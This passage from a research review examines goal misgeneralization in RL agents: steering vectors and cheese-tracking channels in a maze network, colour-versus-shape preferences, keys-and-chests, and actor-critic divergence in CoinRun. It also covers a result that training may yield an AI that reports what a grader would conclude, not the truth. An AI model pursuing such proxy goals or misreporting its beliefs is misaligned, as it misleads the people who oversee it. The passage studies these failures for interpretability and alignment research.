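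In many mazes the mouse then went to the target region and ignored the real cheese. The researchers chose an edit value of 5.5 by trying different strengths on one maze, whereas cheese normally produces a value of only about 0.6 in this channel. When they instead overwrote the whole channel with −0.2 everywhere except at the target, the result was much the same, so the negative values in the rest of the channel seem to matter little.

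The edit worked reliably for targets in the upper right and less reliably elsewhere. For the largest mazes, a member of the team guessed, without calculating the rates, that editing about eleven activations would succeed half the time for targets in the top left and about 14% of the time for targets in the bottom right.

To measure this more carefully, Mini and colleagues calculated a *normalized path probability* for each target square. They took the unique shortest path from the start to the target, multiplied the probabilities of the correct action at every step, and took the root that corresponds to the number of steps. For a path of t steps, where the correct action at square s_i is a_i, this is

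P_path = (π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(a_{t−1} | s_{t−1}))^(1/t)

The root keeps long paths from scoring lower just because they are long. A mouse that takes each correct step with probability 0.9 scores 0.9 on a path of any length.

They removed the cheese from the mazes and tried every open square as a target. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 for editing channel 55 alone and 0.695 for editing all eleven channels. Editing several channels worked better even when they strengthened the single-channel edit.

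These scores differ from the share of runs in which the mouse reaches the target. Suppose a ten-step path has nine squares where the mouse takes the correct step with probability 0.98 and one fork where that probability is 0.01. The mouse would complete the path less than 1% of the time, but the score would be 0.62. A difference of 0.05 in the average score could therefore correspond to a large or a small difference in how often the mouse reaches the target.

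Placing real cheese on the target square, with no edit, gave higher scores than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms that they did not find. But part of the gap may come from the edits themselves, which put an unnaturally strong signal at one point of a grid that doesn't line up exactly with the maze squares. The experiment does not show how much each contributes.

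The edits do count against the idea that the network used the cheese as a landmark for finding the top-right corner. It could have learned to do this because the cheese was always near that corner in training. If it had, a false cheese signal in one channel that contradicted the real one in another could have confused the mouse's navigation. But the mouse generally kept moving competently, either to the target or to one of its usual destinations.

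### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

Another kind of edit changes the whole layer at once. Write A(m, c, s) for the 32,768 activations at this layer when the maze is m, the cheese is at c and the mouse is on square s. Let s₀ be the starting square and ∅ mean that there is no cheese. The *cheese vector* is the difference that the cheese makes when the mouse is at the start:

V_cheese(m, c) = A(m, c, s₀) − A(m, ∅, s₀)

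The researchers add a multiple α of this vector to the activations at every step of the run:

A′(m, c, s) = A(m, c, s) + α · V_cheese(m, c)

Setting α = −1 subtracts the vector, and α = +1 adds it. Subtracting it at the starting square necessarily gives exactly the activations for the same maze without cheese. At other squares this result is not guaranteed, because the activations change as the mouse moves but the vector stays fixed.

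Across 100 mazes, subtracting the vector lowered the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. Adding it had almost no effect. Adding random numbers of similar size made the mouse's movements incoherent, so the drop in cheese-seeking is not just a result of disturbing the layer.

The *top-right vector* uses a second version of the maze, m′, altered so that the mouse can reach a square further up in the top right. Leaving the cheese out of the notation, it is

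V_corner(m) = A(m′, s₀) − A(m, s₀)

Mini and colleagues give this order in an appendix. Their main text reverses it, subtracting the activations for the altered maze without cheese from those for the original maze with cheese. The appendix version fits their results better, since they found that a path to the extreme top right makes the mouse more inclined to go there. Adding the vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, and in one maze it went all the way up where it had previously stopped short. To their surprise, subtracting the vector did not make the mouse less likely to head for the corner.

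Adding the cheese vector did not make the mouse seek cheese more, which is evidence against the team's initial idea that the vector represents a general motivation to seek cheese. Grietzer suggested that it instead affects whether the network registers cheese at a particular place. On this account, adding the vector has no effect because the network already registers the cheese that is there, while subtracting it removes that signal. A ceiling effect could explain part of the result, because the mouse was already likely to turn towards the cheese in many mazes. But the median starting probability was 0.81, which left room for an increase in at least half of the mazes.

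A similar explanation could work for the top-right vector, although the researchers did not test it. The altered maze has an open path in the extreme top right, and the original maze doesn't. Adding the vector could make the network respond as if the path were there, while subtracting it would remove a feature that was never present. Mini and colleagues propose instead that the network tracks how much priority to give the corner and that the vector raises this priority. That explains why adding the vector works, but not why subtracting it doesn't. On either account, the agent is still drawn to the corner in ordinary mazes after the vector is subtracted, so the vector does not isolate the cause of that attraction.

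The researchers also subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector in the same run. They got both effects and were surprised that the edits did not interfere with each other. But at a decision square, ignoring the cheese and preferring the corner both favour the same exit. Adding the top-right vector while strengthening the signal for a distant piece of cheese would better test whether the edits are independent, because they would then steer the mouse in different directions.

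### Does channel 55 hold a goal or a belief?

A commenter on the original write-up asked why the team described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese, when the channel might only hold the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change that belief but could leave the motivation unchanged.

Grietzer replied that several channels track the position of the cheese, but that each seems to encourage its own form of cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. The team had some evidence for this, since editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, while editing channel 42 affected the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. Ulisse Mini's analysis also suggested that later layers use channels 42 and 55 differently.

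Turner replied that he uses "motivation" to mean the part of the network's computation that "locally attracts the agent to a target portion of the maze", where the target follows the cheese when there is any. On this definition, changing where the mouse perceives the cheese to be is one way of changing its motivation to seek cheese. He added that any motivation must eventually break down into operations that individually do not look like motivation.

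The commenter agreed that motivation is made of simpler parts, but thought the distinction mattered for controlling more capable agents. They argued that editing a belief has predictable results only if the path from that belief to the agent's actions is simple. In an agent that makes complicated plans, such edits would not reliably produce a chosen kind of behaviour, such as putting the red balls in the blue basket. The commenter would keep the word "values" for parts of an agent that do allow such control. Turner agreed that editing beliefs would not be a practical way to control very capable systems, and said he was mainly interested in how training shapes an agent's motivations.

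Their disagreement is therefore mostly about words, but the commenter's distinction matters because channel 55 alone can't show that the mouse seeks cheese. A mouse that had learned to avoid cheese would also need to know where the cheese is, and could have exactly the same channel. The evidence that the mouse seeks the cheese comes from how the later layers use the channel's signal, which the researchers observed by editing the signal and watching where the mouse went.

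The edit's successes and failures also look more like the effects of changing a belief than of installing a complete goal. If the edit had installed the goal "go to this square", the mouse should have gone there wherever the square was. Instead, it often ignored targets far from the path to the corner, just as it ignored real cheese in such places. The edit seems to supply a position, which the rest of the network then treats much like the position of real cheese. Grietzer's point that the channels have different effects makes it less likely that they are interchangeable copies of one belief, but they could still all be beliefs that the later layers use differently.

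### Hiding the cheese, and a test by layer

If subtracting the cheese vector merely hides the cheese, it should have the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture, and it should work in any maze with cheese in the same place. Mini and colleagues found that a vector from one maze did work in another with very different walls but cheese in the same position. It generally still worked if the cheese was within about two squares of that position, but it had no effect in a maze where the cheese was elsewhere. A vector that reduced the mouse's general interest in cheese would not depend on where the cheese is.

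They also compared the edited network with an unedited network in a maze without cheese. The mouse behaved essentially identically in two of their examples but differently in a third. They conclude that hiding the cheese is an important approximation to what the vector does, but "not the whole story".

Another commenter proposed studying this by subtracting the cheese vector at different layers, starting with the pixels of the picture. Subtracting it from the pixels erases the cheese, so the mouse must behave as it would in a maze without cheese. The commenter expected the method to keep working in later layers as long as the network is mostly decoding the picture. At the layer where it stops working, the network should have started to plan the mouse's moves.

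The reasoning depends on the vector coming from the starting square. In layers whose activations describe the maze, the cheese's contribution should be much the same wherever the mouse is, so the same vector can remove it everywhere. In layers whose activations describe what the mouse should do next, the cheese's contribution will change as the mouse moves. For example, it might favour going up at the start but left three junctions later, so subtracting the starting-square vector there would remove the wrong signal.

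Mini and colleagues reported the vector's effect at one layer, halfway through the network, where it worked well. This suggests that the layer is still largely decoding the maze rather than choosing moves. Testing the vector at every layer could show where this changes, but a failure at a later layer would be ambiguous. The network might have begun to choose moves, or its later computations might mix the maze's features so that subtracting a fixed vector no longer removes any one of them.

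### Where the corner takes over

A follow-up project in July 2023 examined the same network's last convolutional layer, just before the network combines information from the whole maze. It began with two mazes that differed by a single wall, so that the mouse had to go up to reach the cheese in one and right in the other, and searched for channels whose activations differed between them. The activations in channel 121 summed to more than 35 in the layouts where the path to the cheese led up, and to about 10 or less in the others.

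This channel seems to push the mouse in a direction, whereas channel 55 marks a place in the maze. When the cheese was in the trained 5 by 5 region, a sum above 30 meant the path to the cheese almost certainly led up. The project then took large mazes with the cheese outside that region, put the mouse on the decision square, and kept the cases where the sum was above 30. The mouse still went up about 95% of the time, but this usually took it away from the cheese.

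Channel 73 had the same role for going right. When the cheese was in the trained region and the sum was above 30, the path to the cheese led right in 98% of cases, and the mouse went right in all of those. When the cheese was outside the region, the mouse still went right in 98% of cases, but the cheese was in that direction in only 33%. In the other 65%, going right led to the corner.

The project set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes of 15 by 15 squares, with the cheese in the bottom right corner. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of these mazes, up from 40% before the edit. This shows that the channel affects the mouse's behavior, but it is weaker evidence that the channel represents the corner. The mouse rarely needs to go up to reach the bottom right, so removing any upward push would tend to help, whatever the push was for. Other channels also contribute. When the project set 16 of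 the most important ones to zero in one maze, the mouse's action probabilities changed a lot, but it would still have gone to the cheese.

Halfway through the network, several channels mark the position of the cheese even when it lies outside the trained region. By the last convolutional layer, channels that lead to the cheese in familiar mazes often lead to the corner in unfamiliar ones. The choice between cheese and corner must therefore happen mostly in the layers between, although nobody has traced the computation from the cheese-tracking channels to the directional ones. The project's author guessed that the mouse first learned to go to the corner, then began learning to go to the cheese, and that training ended before the earlier habit had disappeared.

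Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied one of Langosco and colleagues' maze networks using saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that contribute most to the network's output, and images of each channel's activations. In the first convolutional layer they found channels that respond to walls, paths and corners, but none that clearly singled out the mouse or the cheese. Slightly deeper in the network, some channels responded around the mouse, but none responded only to the cheese.

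Trim and Grayston considered two explanations. The network might ignore the cheese because the cheese's position in training was so predictable, or it might recognise the cheese only in deeper layers. The cheese-tracking channels halfway through the network favour the second explanation, at least for the n = 5 network. Trim and Grayston grouped that layer's activations at each position by similarity, but they could not interpret the result.

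Their saliency maps come from a few mazes they built by hand. With no cheese in the maze, the mouse went up with a probability of over 80%. With the cheese in the bottom left, it went right with a probability of 69%, and the map highlighted a broad area in the top right and, much more faintly, the cheese. They wondered whether the mouse was heading for the top-right corner on its way to the cheese, so they put it in that corner to see whether it would then turn towards the cheese. It went down with a probability of about 51%, and left towards the cheese with a probability of less than 10%. This counts against the idea, though it is only one maze. The faint highlight on the cheese is consistent with a network that detects the cheese but steers the mouse elsewhere, but a saliency map cannot show this as directly as an edit to the activations.

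In all these studies, researchers had to work out the candidate goals after someone else had trained the network. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead trains convolutional agents in mazes where the researchers choose the colour and shape of the goal object and sometimes add a distractor object that doesn't affect the reward.

### Compared with the behavioural statistics

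Looking inside the network helps most clearly in deciding between the two explanations for ignored cheese. The regression could not show whether the mouse failed to register cheese far from the corner. Channels halfway through the network follow the cheese around the maze, and copying a distant cheese position into them often leaves the mouse heading for the corner. The network can therefore probably detect cheese outside the trained region. The researchers judged how accurately the channels mark the cheese mainly by looking at examples. It would be better to measure this accuracy in mazes where the mouse ignores the cheese and in mazes where it doesn't.

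The edits also test the role of location in a more controlled way than the regression, because the researchers could change only the target and keep the maze and signal strength the same. The mouse was harder to send to squares far from the path to the top right, which agrees with the regression. But it was also less likely to go to those squares before any edit, so part of this pattern reflects where the mouse tends to go anyway. To allow for that, Mini and colleagues divided each target's score by its score without the edit. The edit raised the probability of reaching a square at every distance from the path.

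The internal evidence is much weaker for the corner, the proxy that explains the failure, than for the cheese, the intended goal. The eleven channels track the cheese, but the researchers found no comparable set for the corner, and subtracting the top-right vector did not weaken the mouse's tendency to go there. The directional channels in the last convolutional layer help move the mouse to the corner, but they also help move it to the cheese. The main evidence that the mouse tends to go to the corner is still its behaviour.

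The internal results also don't settle whether the network has several goals or one rule with two parts. Mini and colleagues describe its representations of the goal as redundant and distributed, because several channels carry the position of the cheese and no single one is essential. But a network that follows the rule "go up and to the right, and take the cheese when you are near it" would also need to represent where the cheese is, and could do so in one channel or eleven. We would expect the cheese vector and the top-right vector to have separate effects under that rule too, since it uses both the position of the cheese and the shape of the maze.

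To decide between these descriptions, researchers would have to trace the signal from the middle of the network to the last convolutional layer and see how the position of the cheese combines with the mouse's tendency to head for the corner. Mini and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they did not yet understand in depth how the rest of the network uses the eleven channels. They could redirect the mouse in many mazes, but they could not predict from the activations whether it would reach the cheese in a new maze, and still relied on the regression for that.

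The edits may also have worked as well as they did because this network is unusually easy to study. Its channels are laid out like the maze, so a researcher can see where the cheese signal is and move it by hand. Similar attempts to change a language model's goal in a grid world have been much less successful.

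## Yellow gem or red line: when a test leaves several explanations open

Langosco and colleagues built a second version of the maze, with a yellow diagonal line in place of the cheese. They put the line in a random place in every training maze, so location could not serve as a proxy and the agent had to find the line by sight. The test mazes replaced the yellow line with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, again in random places, so the agent could match either the colour or the shape of its old target.

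The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs. The researchers left out runs in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem, and noted that it occasionally got stuck in a corner. The sampling error is about six percentage points either way, so this agent clearly favoured the gem.

Whether that was a failure depends on what the designers wanted. When Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese, the test still had a right answer because the training reward still applied to the cheese. Here the agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow line, and neither test object is one. "Reward anything yellow" and "reward any line" both fit every reward the agent received. If the designers wanted yellow objects, the agent did the right thing in 89% of runs. If they wanted lines, this is goal misgeneralization, and Langosco and colleagues use the term here only on that condition. If they had never thought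 about gems, the behaviour is neither a success nor a failure until they decide which they want.

### From "prefers yellow" to a colour channel

"The agent prefers yellow" is also only one description of what it did. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) tried to reproduce the result and found that shrinking the game's images could erase the objects. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent, which leaves two or three pixels per square in the largest mazes. In a sample of 100 levels, the line vanished from the agent's view about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. The two yellows were also slightly different shades, and the red line had a few yellow pixels.

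They consider the original result fairly weak for this reason. A rough calculation suggests that visibility does not explain all of it. If an agent had no preference, went to whichever object it could see, and chose at random when it saw both or neither, it would pick the gem about 65% of the time, well below 89%.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a cleaner version in which every maze was 5 by 5 squares without dead ends, so the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. They also redrew the objects in pure colours. These changes cut a training run from about 40 hours to 40 minutes, and they trained over 1,000 agents.

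The researchers tested each agent on 1,000 new levels and recorded which object it reached first. An agent heading for one object accidentally stepped on an invisible second one about 20% of the time, so they counted reaching one object first in 80% of levels as a full preference. They measured capability by episode length, which was about 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random.

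In the first experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line in mazes with textured backgrounds. Most agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original study. When the researchers made the line green, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. When the line was blue, some agents could no longer navigate.

The explanation they propose lies in how the agent receives a picture: as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, with no blue. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line in the red grid alone, the green grid alone or both, and training rewards all of these equally. On a black background, a red line is invisible in the green grid and a green line is invisible in the red grid. The candidate goals then make different predictions:

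| What the agent looks for | Yellow gem or red line | Yellow gem or green line | Green line or red line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything yellow | Gem | Gem | No preference |
| A line of any colour | Red line | Green line | No preference |
| The line as it appears in the red channel | Red line | Gem | Red line |
| The line as it appears in the green channel | Gem | Green line | Green line |

The original test covers only the first column of predictions, where an agent that seeks yellow objects and an agent that uses the green channel both take the gem. A test with a green line and a red line distinguishes these two agents, because both lines have the same shape and neither is yellow.

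Ramanauskas and Şimşek ran this test on 100 new agents trained on a black background. Many had no strong preference, which would fit agents that use both channels, and the rest split roughly evenly between the two lines. Agents that favoured green over red lines also tended to favour the yellow gem over the red line, as the last row of the table predicts, but this relationship explained only 56% of the variation between agents, less than the researchers had expected.

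Some behaviour doesn't fit any row of the table. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well as colour. The researchers also trained 100 agents on a red line against black, where only one channel shows the line, and expected no misgeneralization. When offered a yellow line or a red gem, these agents split about evenly, and the researchers could not explain why. The channel a network uses explains part of the preference, and the evidence for that explanation is also behavioural.

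### The same training, a different preference

The 100 agents in each experiment differed only in their random seed, the number that set the network's starting parameters and the selection of training levels. Langosco and colleagues had seen the preference for the gem in several training runs, but agents that all preferred the gem to the red line made different choices when the line was green. Consistent results on one test therefore don't show that the training reliably teaches one goal, because agents with different goals can make the same choice on that test.

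The backgrounds may also partly explain the near-uniform preference for the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the game's textures are unevenly spread over the three colour channels, which may make an object easier to see in one channel than in another. With black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines became much more alike.

The researchers also trained 512 agents on a white line, which shows in all three colour channels, and found rare exceptions. Only one of the 512 navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A researcher who trained only a handful of agents would almost certainly have missed it. But the mazes were tiny and the colours artificial, and the researchers expect that more complex agents trained on images could have real preferences for colour or shape.

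### Keys and chests

In the yellow-line maze, "yellow" and "line" were equally good guides to reward during training. Langosco and colleagues also built a task whose proxy was imperfect from the start. An agent moves through a maze, picks up keys by touching them, and opens a chest by touching it while holding a key. Opening a chest uses up one key and is the only way to earn reward.

In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it tried to collect the pictures of its keys that the game shows in the top right corner, and spent the rest of the episode there with chests still closed.

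As in the cheese maze, the detours alone reduce the agent's return only slightly, because the discount is only 0.1% per step. The agent loses more when it never reaches the chest.

Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that keys were easier to learn from because they offer more frequent signs of progress than chests. Other descriptions also fit, and two hypothetical tests would separate them:

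| What the agent pursues | It holds a key; a chest is 3 steps one way, a spare key 30 steps the other | It holds several keys; none remain in the maze, and one chest is far from the inventory pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Keys for their own sake | Spare key | No clear direction |
| Opened chests, but it overrates spare keys | Chest | Chest |
| Keys while any remain, then chests | Spare key | Chest |
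| Anything that looks like a key | Spare key, or the picture of the one it holds | Inventory pictures |

The test with the near chest separates an agent that overvalues spare keys from the other three, and the maze without keys separates those three from each other. In the original test, an agent that pursues keys for their own sake is easy to confuse with one that pursues keys while any remain and then chests. Both gather surplus keys first, and they differ only in what they do when the keys run out.

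All the predictions assume the agent can still navigate these unusual layouts. An agent that wanders in the second test might be pursuing keys for their own sake, or it might be lost. A later section describes a language model in a grid world that is also drawn to useless keys.

### Two kinds of unidentifiability

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how much an ideal observer could learn from behaviour with enough tests, if the agent acts optimally for some hidden reward function. They also named the two kinds of ambiguity that Langosco and colleagues later borrowed.

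*Representational unidentifiability* is the kind that no test can remove. If R gives a reward for each state, α is a positive number and c is any constant, then R and αR + c have the same optimal policies in every environment. For example, subtracting 1 and dividing by 3 turns rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states into the equivalent rewards 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The agent has the same preferences in different units, so we can ignore the difference. A constant reward is a special case, because it makes all behaviour optimal and no observation can rule it out.

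*Experimental unidentifiability* is the kind that a new environment can remove. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent on a grid always takes a shortest path to square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps square y gives a smaller reward and the agent passes through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. Moving the walls can show that y is rewarding too. In a further layout, the agent goes to y, 4 steps away, instead of x, 11 steps away. If it discounts rewards by 20% per step, y's reward must be at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of x's.

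For an observer who can build any environment, Amin and Singh give a procedure that recovers the reward function as closely as desired, apart from its units:

1. Offer the agent direct choices between pairs of states. Each round halves the candidates for the best state, and the same method finds the worst.
2. For every other state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. The odds at which the agent is indifferent give the state's value.
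3. Adjust the odds and repeat, halving the uncertainty each time.

For a maze of 625 squares, this takes about ten environments to find the best square, ten to find the worst and seven to place the rest within 1%. The number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of squares.

A real experimenter can move walls but cannot let the mouse jump across the maze, so Amin and Singh also simulated an observer who could only build walls. The maze was a 10 by 10 grid in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. After seeing the agent in a single maze, even the best standard method misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5. After 25 mazes chosen to be informative, the largest error averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two random selection methods. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks to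 resolve the ambiguity, with the aim of generalizing to new ones.

These results assume that the agent acts optimally in every environment, that its reward function never changes, and that the experimenter knows how each environment works and which states could carry reward. Trained agents fit these assumptions poorly. Some of the yellow-line agents stopped navigating properly when they met a blue line, so their choices there are weak evidence about their goals. And an experimenter who assigns rewards to "yellow object" and "red object" would never discover that an agent responds to the green channel, no matter how many mazes they built.

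### When the goal is known but the beliefs are not

An observer can know an agent's goal and still be unable to predict what it will do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an agent that acts on a world model, an internal account of what causes what. They assume at first that the agent maximises a known outcome and that its beliefs about the effect of each decision are correct in the training environment. They call such an agent *grounded*.

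In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments to make as many patients healthy as possible. In training, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. Under treatment 1, all of these patients end up healthy, and under treatment 0 half of them do. The hospital then gives everyone a second drug that makes their blood pressure good. Which treatment will the AI now choose?

The training data cover only the 40% of patients who already had good blood pressure, so they don't show how the other 60% would respond to each treatment once the drug has changed their blood pressure. Treatment 1 might therefore work for anywhere from 40% of all patients (if none of the 60% respond) to 100% (if they all do). For treatment 0 the range is 20% to 80%. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that both match the training data exactly. Treatment 1 works for 80% of patients and treatment 0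 for 20% in the first model, while treatment 0 works for 80% and treatment 1 for 40% in the second. Nobody can tell from past behaviour which model the AI has learned.

Their first theorem gives the exact condition under which an observer can rule a decision out. Write z for the value to which a known intervention sets some feature, here good blood pressure, and Y for the outcome, scaled between 0 and 1. If the agent has no other information about the case, the observer can rule out decision d* if and only if some other decision d satisfies

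P_d(z) · E_d[Y | z] > P_d*(z) · E_d*[Y | z] + 1 − P_d*(z)

Here P_d(z) is the share of training cases with the value z under decision d, and E_d[Y | z] is the average outcome in those cases. The left side is the worst that d could do and the right side is the best that d* could do. In the example, 0.4 is not greater than 0.8, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. If 90% of the training patients had good blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, treatment 1 would work for at least 90% of patients and treatment 0 for at most 55%, so the observer could rule out treatment 0.

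Watching the agent in several environments narrows the ranges. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent knows only that something about the environment has changed, and not how, no data can rule out any decision.

They also consider an agent that has learned a proxy for the outcome. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to the outcome, behaviour in training gives no information about choices elsewhere. In the medical example, suppose that whenever the test result indicates health, the AI's own measure agrees at least 90% of the time. The observer can then conclude that the AI rates treatment 1 at most 0.64 below treatment 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.4 when the goal was known. This bound is still too loose to predict which treatment the AI will choose.

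The theorems depend on the agent behaving as if it had a causal model and maximising expected utility, and on the observer having data on every decision in training. Bellot and colleagues show how to relax the requirements of perfect beliefs and perfect maximising, but the resulting ranges are wider. The observer also has to know what the agent is trying to achieve, or at least how its proxy relates to that, which is what the test of the yellow-line agent was supposed to find out.

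### Goals that match throughout training

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both have the same set of optimal policies in every training situation. Suppose that in some other situation, every policy that is best for the second goal does very badly on the first. Their lemma states that if a training method may produce any agent that performs optimally in training, it may then produce one that pursues the second goal.

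The proof uses an agent that pursues the second goal perfectly everywhere. In training, this agent also performs perfectly on the first goal, so the method may produce it. In the new situation, it competently does the wrong thing.

The mouse that always found cheese in the corner square fits this description, but the keys-and-chests agent does not, because gathering keys and sometimes visiting chests was not an optimal way to open chests even in training. The theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues covers such cases because it does not require training to reach the best possible score.

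Friedl and colleagues apply the lemma to honesty. Developers might want an AI to report its beliefs about things they cannot check, but they can reward only answers that a grader judges to be right. For example, an AI might learn to predict an engineer's labels of code as correct or incorrect. If the engineer makes no mistakes during training but would miss subtler bugs later, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would conclude" earn the same reward in training. A method that is indifferent between agents that perform perfectly in training may produce either. If the engineer makes predictable mistakes during training, every agent that performs optimally will repeat them.

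"Impossibility" here means that there is no certainty. The lemma does not give the probability that training produces the wrong goal, and it depends mainly on the assumption that the method may produce any optimal agent. The honesty results also assume that the developers and the AI describe the world with the same variables and that the AI makes no mistakes about what it observes. The theorem about predictable mistakes further requires that the AI's answers affect only its reward.

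Real training methods favour some goals over others that earn the same training reward. The agents trained on textured backgrounds mostly went to the gem rather than the red line, although the training reward favoured neither. Such a bias could in principle favour the intended goal, but nobody had chosen this one, and it changed with the background. Friedl and colleagues' result doesn't rule out methods that use more than behaviour, and they suggest using interpretability, the study of a network's internals, to provide feedback during training.

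## An agent whose value estimate and actions disagree

In the game CoinRun, the networks of Langosco and colleagues' agents produce two outputs that point to different goals. One is a probability for each action, and the other is an estimate of how much reward the agent will collect from the current state onwards. The estimate seems a natural place to look for the agent's goal because training fits it to the reward.

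### How the critic trains the actor

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an *actor-critic* method. The *actor* chooses actions, and the *critic* predicts reward. In these agents, both parts of the network share the convolutional layers that process the picture and have separate layers after that.

The critic estimates the *value* of a state s, which is the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it continues from there with its current policy:

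V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ the discount factor. Training moves each estimate towards a target calculated from the rewards that followed.

The actor learns from the critic's errors. When the agent steps from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, the error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

A positive error means the step went better than the critic predicted, so PPO makes that action more probable in that state, while a negative error makes it less probable. For example, a step without reward from a state the critic values at 8 to one it values at 9 gives an error of about +1. In practice, PPO combines the errors of several successive steps and limits how far each round of training can move the probabilities.

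One reason to expect the critic to reveal the agent's goal is that it gives one number for any picture, so researchers can add or remove an object and see whether the number changes. Another is that the actor learned to take steps that raise the critic's estimate, so we might expect it to head for the states with the highest estimates.

### What the critic responds to

Shah and colleagues also found that a CoinRun agent typically ignores a coin moved away from its usual place by the end wall. But this behaviour alone doesn't show whether the critic also ignores the coin or gives it a high value that the actor doesn't follow.

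An earlier study, *Understanding RL Vision*, examined a network trained on ordinary CoinRun levels and found that the coin seemed to raise its value estimate. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) tested the same network on levels where the coin had been moved, and it ran past the coin as their own agents did. When they applied the earlier study's tools to these levels, the coin generally no longer raised the value estimate. They called some of their other results inconclusive because the network still seemed sensitive to coins in some way.

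Jacob Hilton, lead author of *Understanding RL Vision*, pointed out two weaknesses in this comparison. The network was trained on an older version of CoinRun that looks slightly different, so the coin's position was not the only change. jbkjr and Langosco had also used the altered levels to choose which directions in the network's activations to examine, so they might have missed a direction that represented the coin but had a weak effect.

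Langosco and colleagues later tested the critic more directly by comparing its average estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

The result at the end of the level is the most informative. In training, states near the end wall were valuable because the coin was there. Without the coin, an agent that stays at the wall collects nothing, so an accurate critic would give these states a low value. Earlier in the level, the lack of a difference is weaker evidence, because the critic predicts what the agent will collect, not what it could. An agent that runs past most coins will collect only a little more when one is in view.

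To find out which features at the end of the level raise the estimate, Langosco and colleagues made *attribution maps*, which show how much the critic's estimate would change if each pixel changed slightly. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, and occasionally highlighted enemies and buzzsaws. They looked only at the size of each pixel's influence because the direction was often hard to understand; buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise the value. They concluded only that the wall seems to matter more than the coin, which might still matter somewhat.

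Removing a coin changes an image much more than slightly changing a pixel does, so the comparison of images is better evidence about the coin. The maps also indicate that, of the things visible at the end of a level, the critic probably responds to the wall.

### A wall that the agent can pass through

When the end wall is solid, an agent that seeks the wall and an agent that moves right both end up against it. Langosco and colleagues separated these two proxies by making the wall permeable. An agent that seeks the wall should stop there, or come back after passing through.

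The agent reached the permeable wall 114 times, and every time it passed through and kept moving right. If the runs were independent, the agent is unlikely to stop at the wall in more than about 3% of cases. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate was highest around step 35, when the agent was just left of the wall, so the agent walked away from the state with the highest estimated value.

Langosco and colleagues conclude that the critic's proxy is the wall and the actor's is "move right". They call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy" because the actor learned from a critic that had itself learned a stand-in for the intended goal, the coin.

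The experiment is strong evidence against wall-seeking, but "move right" is not the only remaining description. The agent might be trying to reach the right-hand edge of the world. A level where the route to that edge first leads left could test this. The agent might also just be continuing a habit in a place unlike any it saw in training. jbkjr and Langosco suggest that training favoured going right because it is a simple policy in terms of actions.

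### Why the two can differ

The agent does not use the critic to choose actions. The critic influences the actor only through training, and only in the states the agent visits during training. In CoinRun training, each successful episode ended at the coin, next to the wall, so the agent never experienced a step beyond the coin.

If the critic valued the state by the wall at 9 and the state beyond it at 6, a step through the wall would produce an error of about −3, and PPO would make that step less likely. But Langosco and colleagues did not train the agent in the levels with a permeable wall, so it never received this correction.

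The actor and the critic also need different information. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that estimating value accurately requires features specific to each level that the best policy doesn't need. In CoinRun, for example, the expected reward depends on how much of the level remains, but an agent can go right and avoid obstacles without that information.

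*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) measured this difference in the Procgen games by comparing separate actor and critic networks with a shared network. With separate networks, the critic's activations carried 35% more information about the agent's current training level, and the actor's carried 20% less. The actor's activations carried 23% more information about the action taken between two successive states, and the critic's carried 48% less.

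In the paper's assembly-line example, an agent accepts or rejects parts, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective one. The value of a state depends on how many parts remain, while the best action depends on whether the current part is defective. The most compact representation that still predicts value perfectly would drop the information about the current part. An agent with only this representation could do no better than reject every part.

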